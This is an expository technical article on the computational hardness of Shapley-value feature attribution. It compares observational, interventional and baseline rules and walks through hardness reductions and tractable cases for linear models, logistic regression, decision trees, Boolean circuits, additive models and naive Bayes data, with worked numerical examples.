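# The computational hardness of observational and interventional feature attribution

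## Two ways to leave a feature out, and what makes a computation hard

Feature attribution is a set of machine learning techniques that divide a single prediction among the model's inputs, or features. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a 30 percent risk of default, compared with 12 percent for the average applicant. An attribution divides the 18-point difference among income, age and debts. In general, a model f takes an input x with n features and returns a number, and the attribution is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this form to compare the many methods in the field.

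For a linear model, f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, feature i can be taken to contribute βᵢxᵢ. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, which is impossible for a feature such as a person's height. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no single coefficient per feature, so they need a definition of contribution that works for any function.

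### The Shapley formula

A popular definition is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a way to share a group's earnings among its members. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Let the employees arrive one at a time in random order, and note how much the profit rises when employee i walks in. The average rise over all possible orders is i's Shapley value. For a model, the features take the place of the employees, and "arriving" means that the feature's value becomes known. As a formula:

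φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here N is the set of all n features, S is a coalition (a set of features whose values are known), and the sum runs over every coalition that lacks feature i. The value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the right-hand bracket is the change in expected output when i joins S. The fraction is the share of the n! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, because the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each coalition of one has 1/6, and the coalition of two has 1/3. The attributions of all n features always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the output with every feature known and the expected output with none known.

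### Three value functions

When every feature is known, v(N) is f(x). Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so for smaller coalitions we need a rule for what the model would return. Three such rules are common. In all of them, x_S stands for the known values and Z for a random input from the data distribution.

Observational attribution uses v(S) = E[f(Z) | Z_S = x_S], which is the average output among all inputs that agree with x on the features in S.

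Interventional attribution uses v(S) = E[f(x_S; Z_rest)]. This is the model's average output over many random inputs, each with its features in S overwritten by the values from x.

Baseline attribution uses v(S) = f(x_S; r_rest), where r is one fixed reference input that supplies every missing value.

Suppose a health model reads weight and body mass index, and only the weight is known. The observational rule averages the model's output over the index values found among people of that weight. The interventional rule averages it over everyone's index values, so it runs the model on some combinations that no person could have. If the features are independent, the two rules give the same numbers, because knowing some features gives no information about the rest.

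Interventional values are also the average of many baseline values, with the reference drawn at random from the data. Each draw supplies all the missing features together, so they keep their dependence on one another and lose only their dependence on the known features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that drawing the features separately changes the result. Its example model returns x₁ × x₂, and the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), each half the time. The average output is 0.5. If the two features are drawn separately, the average falls to 0.25, so the attributions for the input (1,1) must add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

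### A copied feature, worked by hand

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the smallest case in which the observational and interventional rules produce different results. The model has two features and returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The input to explain is (1,1), for which the model outputs 1.

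| Known features S | Interventional v(S) | Observational v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. When x₂ = 1 is known, the observational rule uses only the inputs with x₂ = 1. All of them have x₁ = 1 too, so it returns 1. The interventional rule sets x₂ to 1 but still draws x₁ from the full data, where it is 1 half the time.

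Two features can be added in two orders, so each attribution is the average of two changes. Under the interventional rule, x₁ raises the value from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes first or last, and x₂ never changes it, so their attributions are 0.5 and 0. Under the observational rule, whichever feature comes first raises the value from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each attribution is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

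Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 0.5. The interventional pair shows which features the model uses, while the observational pair shows how informative each feature is about the output, and so gives credit to x₂ even though the model doesn't use it. The interventional calculation runs the model on (1,0) and (0,1), inputs that never occur. This is harmless here because the model doesn't use x₂, but a more complicated model could give arbitrary outputs on such inputs. Researchers disagree about which rule gives the better explanation.

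### Where the names come from

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined SHAP values by the observational rule but, because conditional expectations are difficult to compute, suggested approximating them as if the features were independent. That approximation is the interventional rule, so the name has referred to two different quantities from the start. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note that the popular programs KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute the interventional version.

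Sundararajan and Najmi called the observational rule Conditional Expectations Shapley, the fixed-reference rule Baseline Shapley, and the interventional rule Random Baseline Shapley. Janzing and colleagues introduced the terms "observational" and "interventional" to the discussion, borrowing them from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Their intervention acts on the program's inputs. It does not address how the features influence one another in the world, which is the subject of causal attribution.

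Usage varies, so readers should check the definition in each paper. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the interventional rule with Pearl's do-notation, which elsewhere signals a causal model of the features. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues prefers "marginal" over "interventional" to avoid confusion with the causal meaning. *InstaSHAP* (2025) does the same, and calls the three rules "baseline", "marginal" and "conditional". In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), "interventional baseline" means the causal rule, and "random baseline" means the rule that most other papers call interventional.

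### The computational problem

As a computational problem, attribution takes a model, a distribution, an instance x and a feature i as input, and outputs one number, φ_i. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2022) defines the observational version this way, for a chosen class of models and a chosen class of distributions. The model and the distribution are given as finite descriptions, such as a list of weights, a tree or a table of probabilities, and a single prediction must be quick to compute. The paper also defines a yes/no version, where the task is to decide whether φ_i exceeds a threshold t. This version is useful because some standard categories of difficulty cover only yes/no questions.

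An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n³. A problem with such an algorithm counts as tractable. At n = 60, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 216,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a billion billion. For example, suppose a wedding host has two large tables and a list of pairs of guests who must not sit together. The host seats one guest, puts everyone who quarrels with that guest at the other table, and continues in the same way until everyone is seated or two guests who quarrel end up at the same table. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of guests and quarrels.

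With three tables, nobody knows a method that is fast for every guest list. Checking a finished plan is still quick, because one only has to see whether any two guests who quarrel share a table. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every yes/no problem whose yes-answers one can check quickly given the evidence. Deciding whether a plan for three tables exists is NP-hard. A polynomial algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for all the quickly checkable problems. That would mean P = NP, which most theorists think is false.

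A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every yes/no problem whose no-answers one can check quickly. The host's version is "Is it true that no plan works?" One working plan proves that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof that the answer is yes. coNP-hard problems also have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

#P-hard problems (pronounced "sharp P") are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, for example counting the seating plans that work. Counting solutions is never easier than deciding whether one exists, because a host who knows the number of working plans knows whether it is zero. Sometimes counting is far harder. Suppose each shift at a charity shop needs at least one person from a list of volunteers who can cover it. Finding a set of volunteers that covers every shift is trivial, because calling in everyone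 works, but counting all such sets is #P-hard.

### Reductions

Hardness proofs usually work by reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another. For example, seating wedding guests at three tables so that no two who quarrel sit together can be translated into scheduling exams in three slots so that no student has two at once. Each guest becomes an exam, each table becomes a slot, and each quarrel becomes a student who takes both exams. A fast method for every exam timetable would then give a fast method for every wedding, so timetabling is at least as hard as seating. A reduction shows that a new problem is hard only if it translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one.

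Van den Broeck and colleagues give a short reduction from computing a model's average output to computing attributions. The n attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(Z)], the prediction minus the average prediction, so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the average. If a model outputs 0 or 1 on n yes/no features and all inputs are equally likely, its average output times 2ⁿ is the number of inputs it accepts. With 20 features and an average of 0.25, the model accepts 262,144 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the model is the charity's rule, which accepts exactly those sets of volunteers that cover every shift, computing the attributions solves a #P-hard counting problem. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) relies on this link to counting in one of its hardness proofs.

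The argument applies to both the observational and interventional rules, since they start from the same average when nothing is known. It does not apply to baseline attribution, where the total is f(x) − f(r). Computing this difference takes two runs of the model and gives no information about a count, so a proof that baseline attribution is hard needs a different argument.

### Hard for a class, in the worst case

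If explaining a class of models and distributions is NP-hard, coNP-hard or #P-hard, then under the usual assumptions no algorithm can handle every member of the class exactly and in polynomial time. A particular model in the class may still be easy to explain. For example, a model with ten features has 1,024 coalitions, and a laptop can go through them all in moments if each v(S) is quick to compute.

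If attribution is hard for one class of models, it is also hard for any class that contains it. *Additive Models Explained* uses this to show that attribution is #P-hard for classifiers that sum a separate function of each feature, since these include linear classifiers, for which attribution is #P-hard. Tractability carries over only from a class to its special cases. A hardness result for a very simple class of models is therefore stronger than one for the class of all models.

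For this reason, general claims about hardness need care. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) says that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute in the worst case, whatever the rule for missing features. That is reasonable for unrestricted models, but it doesn't help someone with a linear regression or a single decision tree. Marzouk and colleagues classify the problem by the combination of model class, distribution and value function. They find polynomial-time algorithms for some combinations and hardness for others, and in some cases changing only the value function changes the result.

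### Two sources of cost

A feature attribution can be hard to compute for two separate reasons, which discussions often conflate. The number of coalitions in the formula's sum doubles with every extra feature, and each v(S) in the sum takes computation of its own. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), a method for measuring confounding in causal studies, counts 1 + 2ᵖ evaluations for p variables and treats the computation needed for one evaluation as a separate constant.

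For a single coalition, the baseline rule takes one run of the model, and the interventional rule takes m runs when the distribution is a dataset of m rows. The observational rule requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, and real data may contain little evidence of it. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps no other person in the dataset shares. This lack of evidence is a statistical difficulty. In the computational problem, the distribution is part of the input, so any remaining hardness exists even when the distribution is known perfectly.

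Attribution can be easy to compute even when the Shapley sum has exponentially many terms. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes a million steps, but a formula gives the total with one multiplication and one division. Some Shapley sums simplify in the same way. In a linear model under the interventional rule, feature i changes the value by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) whichever coalition it joins, where μᵢ is the feature's average, so its attribution is that product. For a model that returns the largest of its M inputs, Lundberg and Lee found a method, Max SHAP, whose running time grows as M² instead of M × 2ᴹ. An exponential running time describes only one algorithm for a problem. The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues reports a running time of n³ × 2ⁿ for observational attribution of linear models with normally distributed features, which leaves open whether a faster method exists,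 and ruling that out takes a reduction.

The sum can be hard to compute even when v(S) is easy to compute. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) analyses a game in which each player has a size and one player acts as gatekeeper. A coalition scores 1 if it includes the gatekeeper and the other members' sizes total at most a fixed limit, and 0 otherwise. Evaluating a coalition takes a short addition and a comparison, but computing the Shapley values is #P-hard. The proof shows that the Shapley values of a set of related games can be used to count the ways to pack items under the limit, which is a #P-hard problem.

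## Independent features: logistic regression and Boolean circuits

When the features are independent, observational and interventional attribution coincide, so they are equally hard to compute. The distribution of n yes/no features is also simple to describe, requiring only n probabilities, so any hardness must come from the model.

Real features are rarely independent, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that they are. First, a model trained only to predict comes with no description of how its inputs are distributed, and the probabilities of independent features are easy to estimate. Second, independence makes many averages much easier to compute.

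### Attributions from averages

As the previous section explained, anyone who can compute a model's attributions can also compute its average output. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, when features are independent, a fast method for computing the average output also gives a fast method for computing the attributions. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. The method for computing the average must work for any choice of feature probabilities, because the proof applies it with different probabilities.

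Take a model F with yes/no features X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ, and let p_j be the probability that X_j = 1. Suppose that the input to explain is all ones. (If it isn't, swap the labels 0 and 1 where needed.) We want the attribution of X₀. Write F₁ for the model with X₀ fixed at 1, and F₀ for the model with X₀ fixed at 0. When X₀ joins a coalition S of the other features, the expected output moves from p₀E[F₁ | X_S = 1] + (1 − p₀)E[F₀ | X_S = 1] to E[F₁ | X_S = 1]. The change is therefore

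(1 − p₀) × ( E[F₁ | X_S = 1] − E[F₀ | X_S = 1] ).

The Shapley weight of S depends only on its size, so we can group the coalitions by size. For a model G, which will be either F₁ or F₀, define

v_k(G) = Σ_{|S| = k} E[G | X_S = 1].

The attribution is then

φ₀ = (1 − p₀) × Σ_{k=0}^{n} ( k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! ) × ( v_k(F₁) − v_k(F₀) ).

Only n + 1 numbers per model remain, but each is still a sum over many coalitions. With n = 60, v₃₀ alone has more than 10¹⁷ terms. The proof avoids adding them one by one with an identity that holds for every z > 0:

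Σ_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k(G) = (1 + z)^n × E_z[G]

Here E_z[G] is the average output of G when each X_j equals 1 with the shifted probability (p_j + z)/(1 + z). Van den Broeck and colleagues derive the identity by exchanging two sums, but it also follows from a coin-tossing argument. For each feature, a separate biased coin sets the feature to 1 with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise the feature is drawn from its own distribution. Each X_j then equals 1 with probability (p_j + z)/(1 + z), so the average output is E_z[G]. The coins set exactly the features in S to 1 with probability z^|S|/(1 + z)^n, and in that case the average output is E[G | X_S = 1]. Weighting these averages by their probabilities, summing over all S, and multiplying by (1 + z)^n gives the identity.

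The left side is a polynomial in z whose coefficients are the unknown v_k. A method for computing averages gives the right side at any z. Evaluating the right side at n + 1 different values of z produces n + 1 linear equations in n + 1 unknowns. These equations have exactly one solution because n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n. For one feature, the procedure requires a number of averages proportional to n, plus about n³ steps to solve the equations.

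As a check, let G = x₁ AND x₂, where each feature is 1 with probability 1/2. The shifted probability is (0.5 + z)/(1 + z) and the average output is its square, so the right side of the identity is (0.5 + z)² = 0.25 + z + z². The coefficients are v₀ = 1/4, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1. Counting directly gives the same values. G outputs 1 a quarter of the time when neither feature is known, half the time when one is known to be 1, and always when both are known to be 1. There are two coalitions with one feature, so v₁ = 2 × 1/2 = 1. A program with access only to average outputs could compute the right side at z = 1, 2 and 3, get 2.25, 6.25 and 12.25, and solve for the same coefficients.

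Now let the full model be x₀ AND x₁ AND x₂. Then F₁ is G and F₀ is always 0, so the attribution of x₀ is 1/2 × (1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1) = 7/24. By symmetry, the other two features have the same attribution. The three add up to 7/8, the difference between the model's output of 1 and its average output of 1/8.

The theorem also covers features with more than two values. A coalition only fixes a feature at its value in x, so the proof can replace each feature with a binary variable for whether it has that value, and average over the other values in proportion to their probabilities.

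The theorem does not cover baseline attribution, which has no probabilities to vary. If the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, v(S) is the model's output with the features in S set to 1 and the rest set to 0. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) analyses this game and shows that computing its Shapley values is equivalent to counting the inputs that the function accepts. The proof requires a class of functions that allows a variable to be replaced with an OR of new variables. An OR of three new variables is true in seven of their eight settings, so the substitution acts like changing the variable's probability to 7/8.

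### Models with an easy average, and models without one

With the theorem in hand, sorting models into tractable and hard ones only requires looking at their average outputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues do this for many common classes:

| Model | Average output with independent features | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Put each feature's mean into the formula | Polynomial time |
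| Factorization machine (linear regression plus products of features) | Replace each product with the product of the means | Polynomial time |
| Decision or regression tree | Add up each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it | Polynomial time |
| Additive tree ensemble | Add up the averages of the trees | Polynomial time |
| Decomposable, deterministic circuit | Work through the gates once | Polynomial time |
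| Logistic regression | Reveals the number of ways to split a list of numbers evenly | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Includes logistic regression | #P-hard |
| Naive Bayes classifier | Has the same form as logistic regression | #P-hard |
| General CNF or DNF formula | Reveals the number of accepted inputs | #P-hard |

A CNF formula is an AND of ORs, and a DNF formula is an OR of ANDs. Computing feature attributions for either is #P-hard even when no feature is negated and each inner OR or AND has only two features. Tree ensembles count as tractable only when they add or average the trees' outputs rather than taking a vote.

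### Why logistic regression is hard

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, as linear regression does, and then passes it through the S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) to get a probability. The curve alone makes computing attributions for the probability #P-hard. Attributions for the weighted sum, known as the log-odds, are as easy to compute as those for linear regression.

The hardness proof is a reduction from number partitioning. Given whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ that add up to 2c, the task is to count the subsets that sum to c. Deciding whether any such subset exists is NP-hard, and counting them is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues build a logistic regression with one yes/no feature per number, where x_i = 1 means k_i is in the subset. The weight on feature i is m × k_i and the constant term is −m × (c + 1/2), for a large m. For a subset with sum s, the model therefore outputs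 σ(m(s − c − 1/2)), which is close to 1 if s is at least c + 1 and close to 0 if s is at most c.

Each subset can be paired with its complement. If a subset sums to c, so does its complement, and the model outputs almost 0 for both. Otherwise one sum is above c and the other is below it, so the two outputs add up to almost 1. If P is the number of subsets that sum to c and all inputs are equally likely, the average output E[F] is about (2ⁿ − P)/2ⁿ⁺¹, so P is about 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ × E[F].

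For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have c = 3, and the even splits are {3} and {1, 2}. With m = 10, the weights are 10, 20 and 30 and the constant is −35. The average output over the eight inputs is about 0.3758, and 8 − 16 × 0.3758 = 1.99, which rounds to the correct count of 2. In general, m only has to grow in proportion to n for the rounding to work, so the weights are not much longer than the original numbers and the translation is fast.

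The features in this proof are independent fair coin flips, so the hardness doesn't come from complicated data. But the proof needs a very precise average. Recovering the count for 30 numbers takes about ten correct decimal places, far more than anyone would need from an explanation. The reduction doesn't rule out a fast method for a rougher estimate. The proof also needs large weights, because number partitioning is hard only when the numbers have many digits.

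### Circuits that add and multiply

A Boolean circuit computes a yes/no output from yes/no features using AND, OR and NOT gates. It is decomposable if the inputs to each AND gate depend on separate features, and deterministic if no two inputs to an OR gate can be 1 at the same time. If a circuit has both properties, we can find the probability that it outputs 1 by working from the features upwards. We multiply the input probabilities at an AND gate, because the inputs depend on separate sets of independent features. We add them at an OR gate, because at most one input can be 1. We subtract the input's probability from 1 at a NOT gate.

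Without these properties, the rules can give the wrong probability. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability 1/2. For the circuit "x₁ AND x₁", which isn't decomposable, multiplying gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. For "x₁ OR x₂", which isn't deterministic, adding gives 1 instead of 3/4. The equivalent circuit "x₁ OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)" has both properties, so the rules give the correct answer, 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

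Polynomial-time attribution for these circuits follows from the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues. At about the same time, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, found a more direct algorithm that doesn't call a separate method for averages many times over. In effect, it carries the polynomial Σ z^k v_k up through the circuit. For an input of all ones:

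- A feature with probability p starts with p + z. The constant term is its average when unknown, and the coefficient of z is its value when known.
- An AND gate multiplies the polynomials of its inputs.
- A NOT gate subtracts its input's polynomial from (1 + z)^m, where m is the number of features below the gate.
- An OR gate adds the polynomials of its inputs, after multiplying each by 1 + z for every feature that it lacks and another input has.

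In the rewritten circuit, x₁ and x₂ each start with 0.5 + z. NOT x₁ becomes (1 + z) − (0.5 + z) = 0.5, and the AND gate becomes 0.5 × (0.5 + z) = 0.25 + 0.5z. Before the final OR, x₁ is multiplied by 1 + z because it lacks x₂, giving 0.5 + 1.5z + z². The sum is 0.75 + 2z + z². So the expected output is 0.75 with neither feature known, the values of the two single-feature coalitions total 2, and the output is 1 with both known. A feature's attribution is calculated by repeating this process with the feature fixed at 1 and then at 0, and combining the coefficients using the Shapley weights.

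Decision trees fit this form because no input can follow two paths and, once we remove repeated tests, every path to a "yes" leaf is an AND of conditions on different features. The class also includes ordered and free binary decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches may merge. Arenas and colleagues extend the algorithm to features with any finite number of values.

They also show that attribution becomes #P-hard if circuits are not required to be both decomposable and deterministic, even when all inputs are equally likely. This is because one property alone places no real restriction on what a circuit can compute. Replacing every "a AND b" with "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)" leaves no AND gates, which makes the circuit decomposable. Replacing every OR gate in the corresponding way makes it deterministic. A fast attribution method for either kind of circuit would therefore work for every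 Boolean circuit, and counting the inputs that an arbitrary circuit accepts is #P-hard. DNF formulas, for example, are decomposable but often not deterministic, and even estimating their attributions to within a fixed percentage is hard.

Another option is to translate a difficult model into a circuit with both properties before explaining it. Arenas and colleagues mention that Bertossi and Leon (2023) did this for binary neural networks and then ran the algorithm on the resulting circuits. The translation can't be fast for every model, because that would also give a fast way to solve the counting problem. But a slow translation may be worthwhile for someone who translates a model once and then explains thousands of its predictions.

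### Additive models

Additive models have the form f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ), where each component fᵢ depends on a single feature. They are popular because people can plot and inspect each feature's effect. *Additive Models Explained* compares versions whose components are splines (smooth curves made from pieces of cubic polynomials), neural networks or boosted trees.

If the model outputs the sum itself, as in regression, the formula for linear models carries over, with f_i(x_i) in place of x_i:

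φ_i = β_i × ( f_i(x_i) − E[f_i(Z_i)] ).

(The paper prints this formula with an extra factor of 1/n, which looks like a slip, since the attributions would then no longer add up to f(x) − E[f(Z)]. The conclusion about running time is unaffected.)

We now only need to average each component over its own feature. If the feature has a handful of possible values, we can try them all, whatever the component is. If it is a 60-digit binary number or a real number, we can't. A spline is still easy to average for common distributions, because we can integrate the polynomials piece by piece. For neural network components the problem is #P-hard, even though each network takes only one feature as input, because a single 60-digit binary number can encode 60 yes/no features and a network can extract them.

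*Additive Models Explained* also lists boosted trees as #P-hard in this setting, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. A tree that uses one feature is a step function with at most one step per leaf, so its average is a short sum that is easy to compute if the probability of each interval is. The average of an ensemble is then the weighted sum of the trees' averages, which is why the table above lists additive tree ensembles as tractable.

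An additive classifier outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Like the curve in logistic regression, this cut-off makes a feature's contribution depend on how close the other features bring the sum to zero. Feature attribution for additive classifiers is #P-hard for all three kinds of component, even when every feature has only a few possible values.

For features with few values, the problem becomes easy again if the weights and component outputs are small whole numbers. By the theorem, we only need the probability that the sum reaches the threshold. An algorithm can compute this by keeping a table of the probability of each possible running total and updating it after each feature. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, each included with probability 1/2, the final table gives probability 2/8 for a total of 3 and 1/8 for each of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The entry for 3 also solves the partition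 problem from the logistic regression proof.

The size of the table depends on the size of the weights. Sixty yes/no features with weights of up to a million have totals of at most 60 million, so filling in the table takes a few billion steps, which a computer can manage. If the weights have 60 binary digits, the table is far too large to fill in. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial, because its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers and exponential in their number of digits. The same table works for logistic regression with small whole-number weights, since we can apply σ to each total and take the average. Coefficients rounded to two decimal places become whole numbers when multiplied by 100, so the method can easily handle a credit scorecard with a few dozen yes/no features.

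*Additive Models Explained* suggests rounding a model's coefficients and grouping feature values into a few bins to make explanation feasible. The resulting attributions are exact for the simplified model but may differ from those of the original, especially for a classifier with many inputs near its threshold, where a small change in the sum can flip the output.

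## A model that reads one feature, with naive Bayes data

When features depend on one another, observational attribution can be much harder to compute than interventional attribution, even for a model that only copies one of its inputs to its output.

The data in this case follow a naive Bayes distribution, which has one class variable X₀ and n other features, called its children, that are independent of one another once we know the class. Flu and its symptoms are a rough example. Fever and cough tend to occur together because flu causes both, but they might occur independently among people with flu and among people without it. For yes/no features, the distribution needs only 2n + 1 probabilities, one for the class and two for each child (one for each class value).

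Let the model be f(x) = x₀. For example, a pharmacy's rule might approve an antiviral drug exactly when the patient has flu, whatever the symptoms. In the interventional case, fixing feature 0 at x₀ changes the expected output from E[X₀] to x₀, whichever other features are already fixed, and fixing any other feature has no effect. Feature 0 therefore gets x₀ − E[X₀] and every other feature gets 0.

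### Flu, fever and cough

Suppose that half the patients have flu, and that fever and cough each occur in 90 percent of patients with flu and 10 percent of the others. The input to explain is (1,1,1), a patient with flu, fever and cough.

Under the observational rule, v(S) is 1 if S includes flu, and otherwise it is the probability of flu given the symptoms in S. With both symptoms known, Bayes' rule gives (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.405/0.41, or about 0.988.

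| Known before flu | Expected output | Rise when flu becomes known | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Fever | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Cough | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Fever and cough | 0.988 | 0.012 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum of the rises gives flu an attribution of about 0.204. Fever raises the expected output by 0.4 if it comes first, by 0.088 if it comes after cough alone, and by nothing once flu is known. Its attribution is therefore 0.4/3 + 0.088/6, or about 0.148, and cough gets the same. The interventional attributions are 0.5 for flu and 0 for fever and cough. Both sets add up to 0.5, but the observational one gives more than half of the total to fever and cough, which the model ignores.

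Adding more symptoms of the same kind reduces flu's attribution. If k such symptoms are present and nothing else is known, the probability of flu is 9ᵏ/(9ᵏ + 1). With ten symptoms, all present, flu's attribution falls to about 0.056, and each symptom gets about 0.044.

That calculation is short even though ten symptoms have 1,024 coalitions. All the symptoms are equally informative, so v(S) depends only on how many of them S contains, and we can group the coalitions by size. We can no longer do this when some symptoms are more informative than others.

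### Linear regression

For a linear regression f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the interventional formula wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) uses only each feature's mean from the data distribution, so it still holds when the features are dependent. For naive Bayes data, the mean of a child Xᵢ is P(X₀ = 1) × P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = 1) + P(X₀ = 0) × P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = 0). Marzouk and colleagues note that LinearSHAP, a standard program for linear models, assumes independent features. They prove that the interventional values stay tractable for a much larger class of distributions, including hidden Markov models.

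Suppose the model is f(x) = 2x₀ + x₁ on the flu data, where x₁ is fever. The output for (1,1,1) is 3 and the average output is 1.5. The interventional attributions are 1 for flu, 0.5 for fever and 0 for cough. The observational ones are about 0.555, 0.543 and 0.403, so cough gets more than a quarter of the total even though its weight in the model is zero.

A similar formula exists for the naive Bayes classifier, which predicts the class from the other features. Explaining this classifier is #P-hard when it outputs a probability, as the previous section noted. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) explains its log-odds instead. The log-odds are a constant plus a sum of one term per feature, wᵢLᵢ(xᵢ), where Lᵢ(xᵢ) is the logarithm of P(xᵢ | class 1)/P(xᵢ | class 0) and wᵢ is the classifier's weight for feature i. The attribution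 of feature i is wᵢ(Lᵢ(xᵢ) − E[Lᵢ(Xᵢ)]). Once each feature's values are sorted into bins, computing all the attributions takes time proportional to the total number of bins.

Lemaire and colleagues write their value function as a conditional expectation, which is the observational rule. But their derivation averages each missing feature over its distribution in the whole population, which is the interventional rule. They justify this step by the naive Bayes assumption, but it makes the features independent only within each class. In the flu data, the probability of a cough is 0.82 for patients with a fever and 0.5 for patients overall. The two rules can therefore give different attributions. Suppose the classifier sees only fever and cough, both present, with all weights equal to 1, and cough instead occurs in 60 percent of flu patients and 40 percent of the others. Their formula gives 2.20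 to fever and 0.41 to cough, while the observational values are 2.05 and 0.55.

### Why the observational sum is hard

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, for f(x) = x₀ and naive Bayes data, deciding whether the observational attribution of X₀ exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard (Theorem 9 in the 2022 journal article, Theorem 8 in the earlier conference version). With independent features, a fast way to compute averages is enough to make attribution tractable. Here the problem is hard even though the model's average output is P(X₀ = 1), which is part of the distribution's description.

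Each conditional probability is easy to compute too. By Bayes' rule, the odds of X₀ = 1 after observing the features in S are the prior odds P(X₀ = 1)/P(X₀ = 0) multiplied by one likelihood ratio P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = 1)/P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = 0) for each feature in S. With 60 children, this takes at most 60 multiplications. The difficulty is adding up the results for 2⁶⁰ coalitions.

The proof is another reduction from number partitioning, this time from the yes/no version: do some of the numbers k₁, …, kₙ, which add up to 2c, sum to c? The reduction creates one child per number, explains the input of all ones, and chooses

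P(X₀ = 1)/P(X₀ = 0) = e^(−m(c + 1/2)) and P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = 1)/P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = 0) = e^(m kᵢ)

for a large m. Multiplying these ratios adds their exponents. If the numbers that belong to the features in S have sum s, then

P(X₀ = 1 | X_S = 1) = σ(m(s − c − 1/2)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. In the proof for logistic regression, the same expression was the model's output for one input. Here it is the expected output for one coalition.

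Learning X₀ always brings the expected output to 1. Since the Shapley weights add up to 1, the attribution is

φ₀ = 1 − Σ_S a_|S| × σ(m(s − c − 1/2)), with a_k = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

As in the logistic regression proof, we pair each coalition S with its complement. The two probabilities add up to almost 0 if S splits the numbers evenly, and to almost 1 otherwise. The two coalitions also have the same weight, because a_k = a_(n−k). If no even split exists, the weighted sum and φ₀ are therefore both almost 1/2. Each pair that splits the numbers evenly lowers the weighted sum by about a_|S| and raises φ₀ by the same amount, so a threshold on φ₀ slightly above 1/2 separates lists that have an even split from lists that don't.

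For example, let m = 10. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 split evenly into {3} and {1, 2}, which raises φ₀ by about a₁ = 1/12, to 0.583. The numbers 1, 1 and 4 have the same total but no even split, and φ₀ is 0.501. A threshold of 0.54 distinguishes the two cases.

With more numbers, the difference can be tiny. With 30 numbers to split into two groups of 15, a single even split raises φ₀ by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. To make the approximation errors smaller than this, m only has to grow in proportion to n. Because the hardness concerns such small differences, sampling may still quickly give an estimate that is correct to two decimal places. The input being explained is also extremely unusual. In the example with 1, 2 and 3, the prior odds of X₀ = 1 are e⁻³⁵, or less than one in a thousand trillion.

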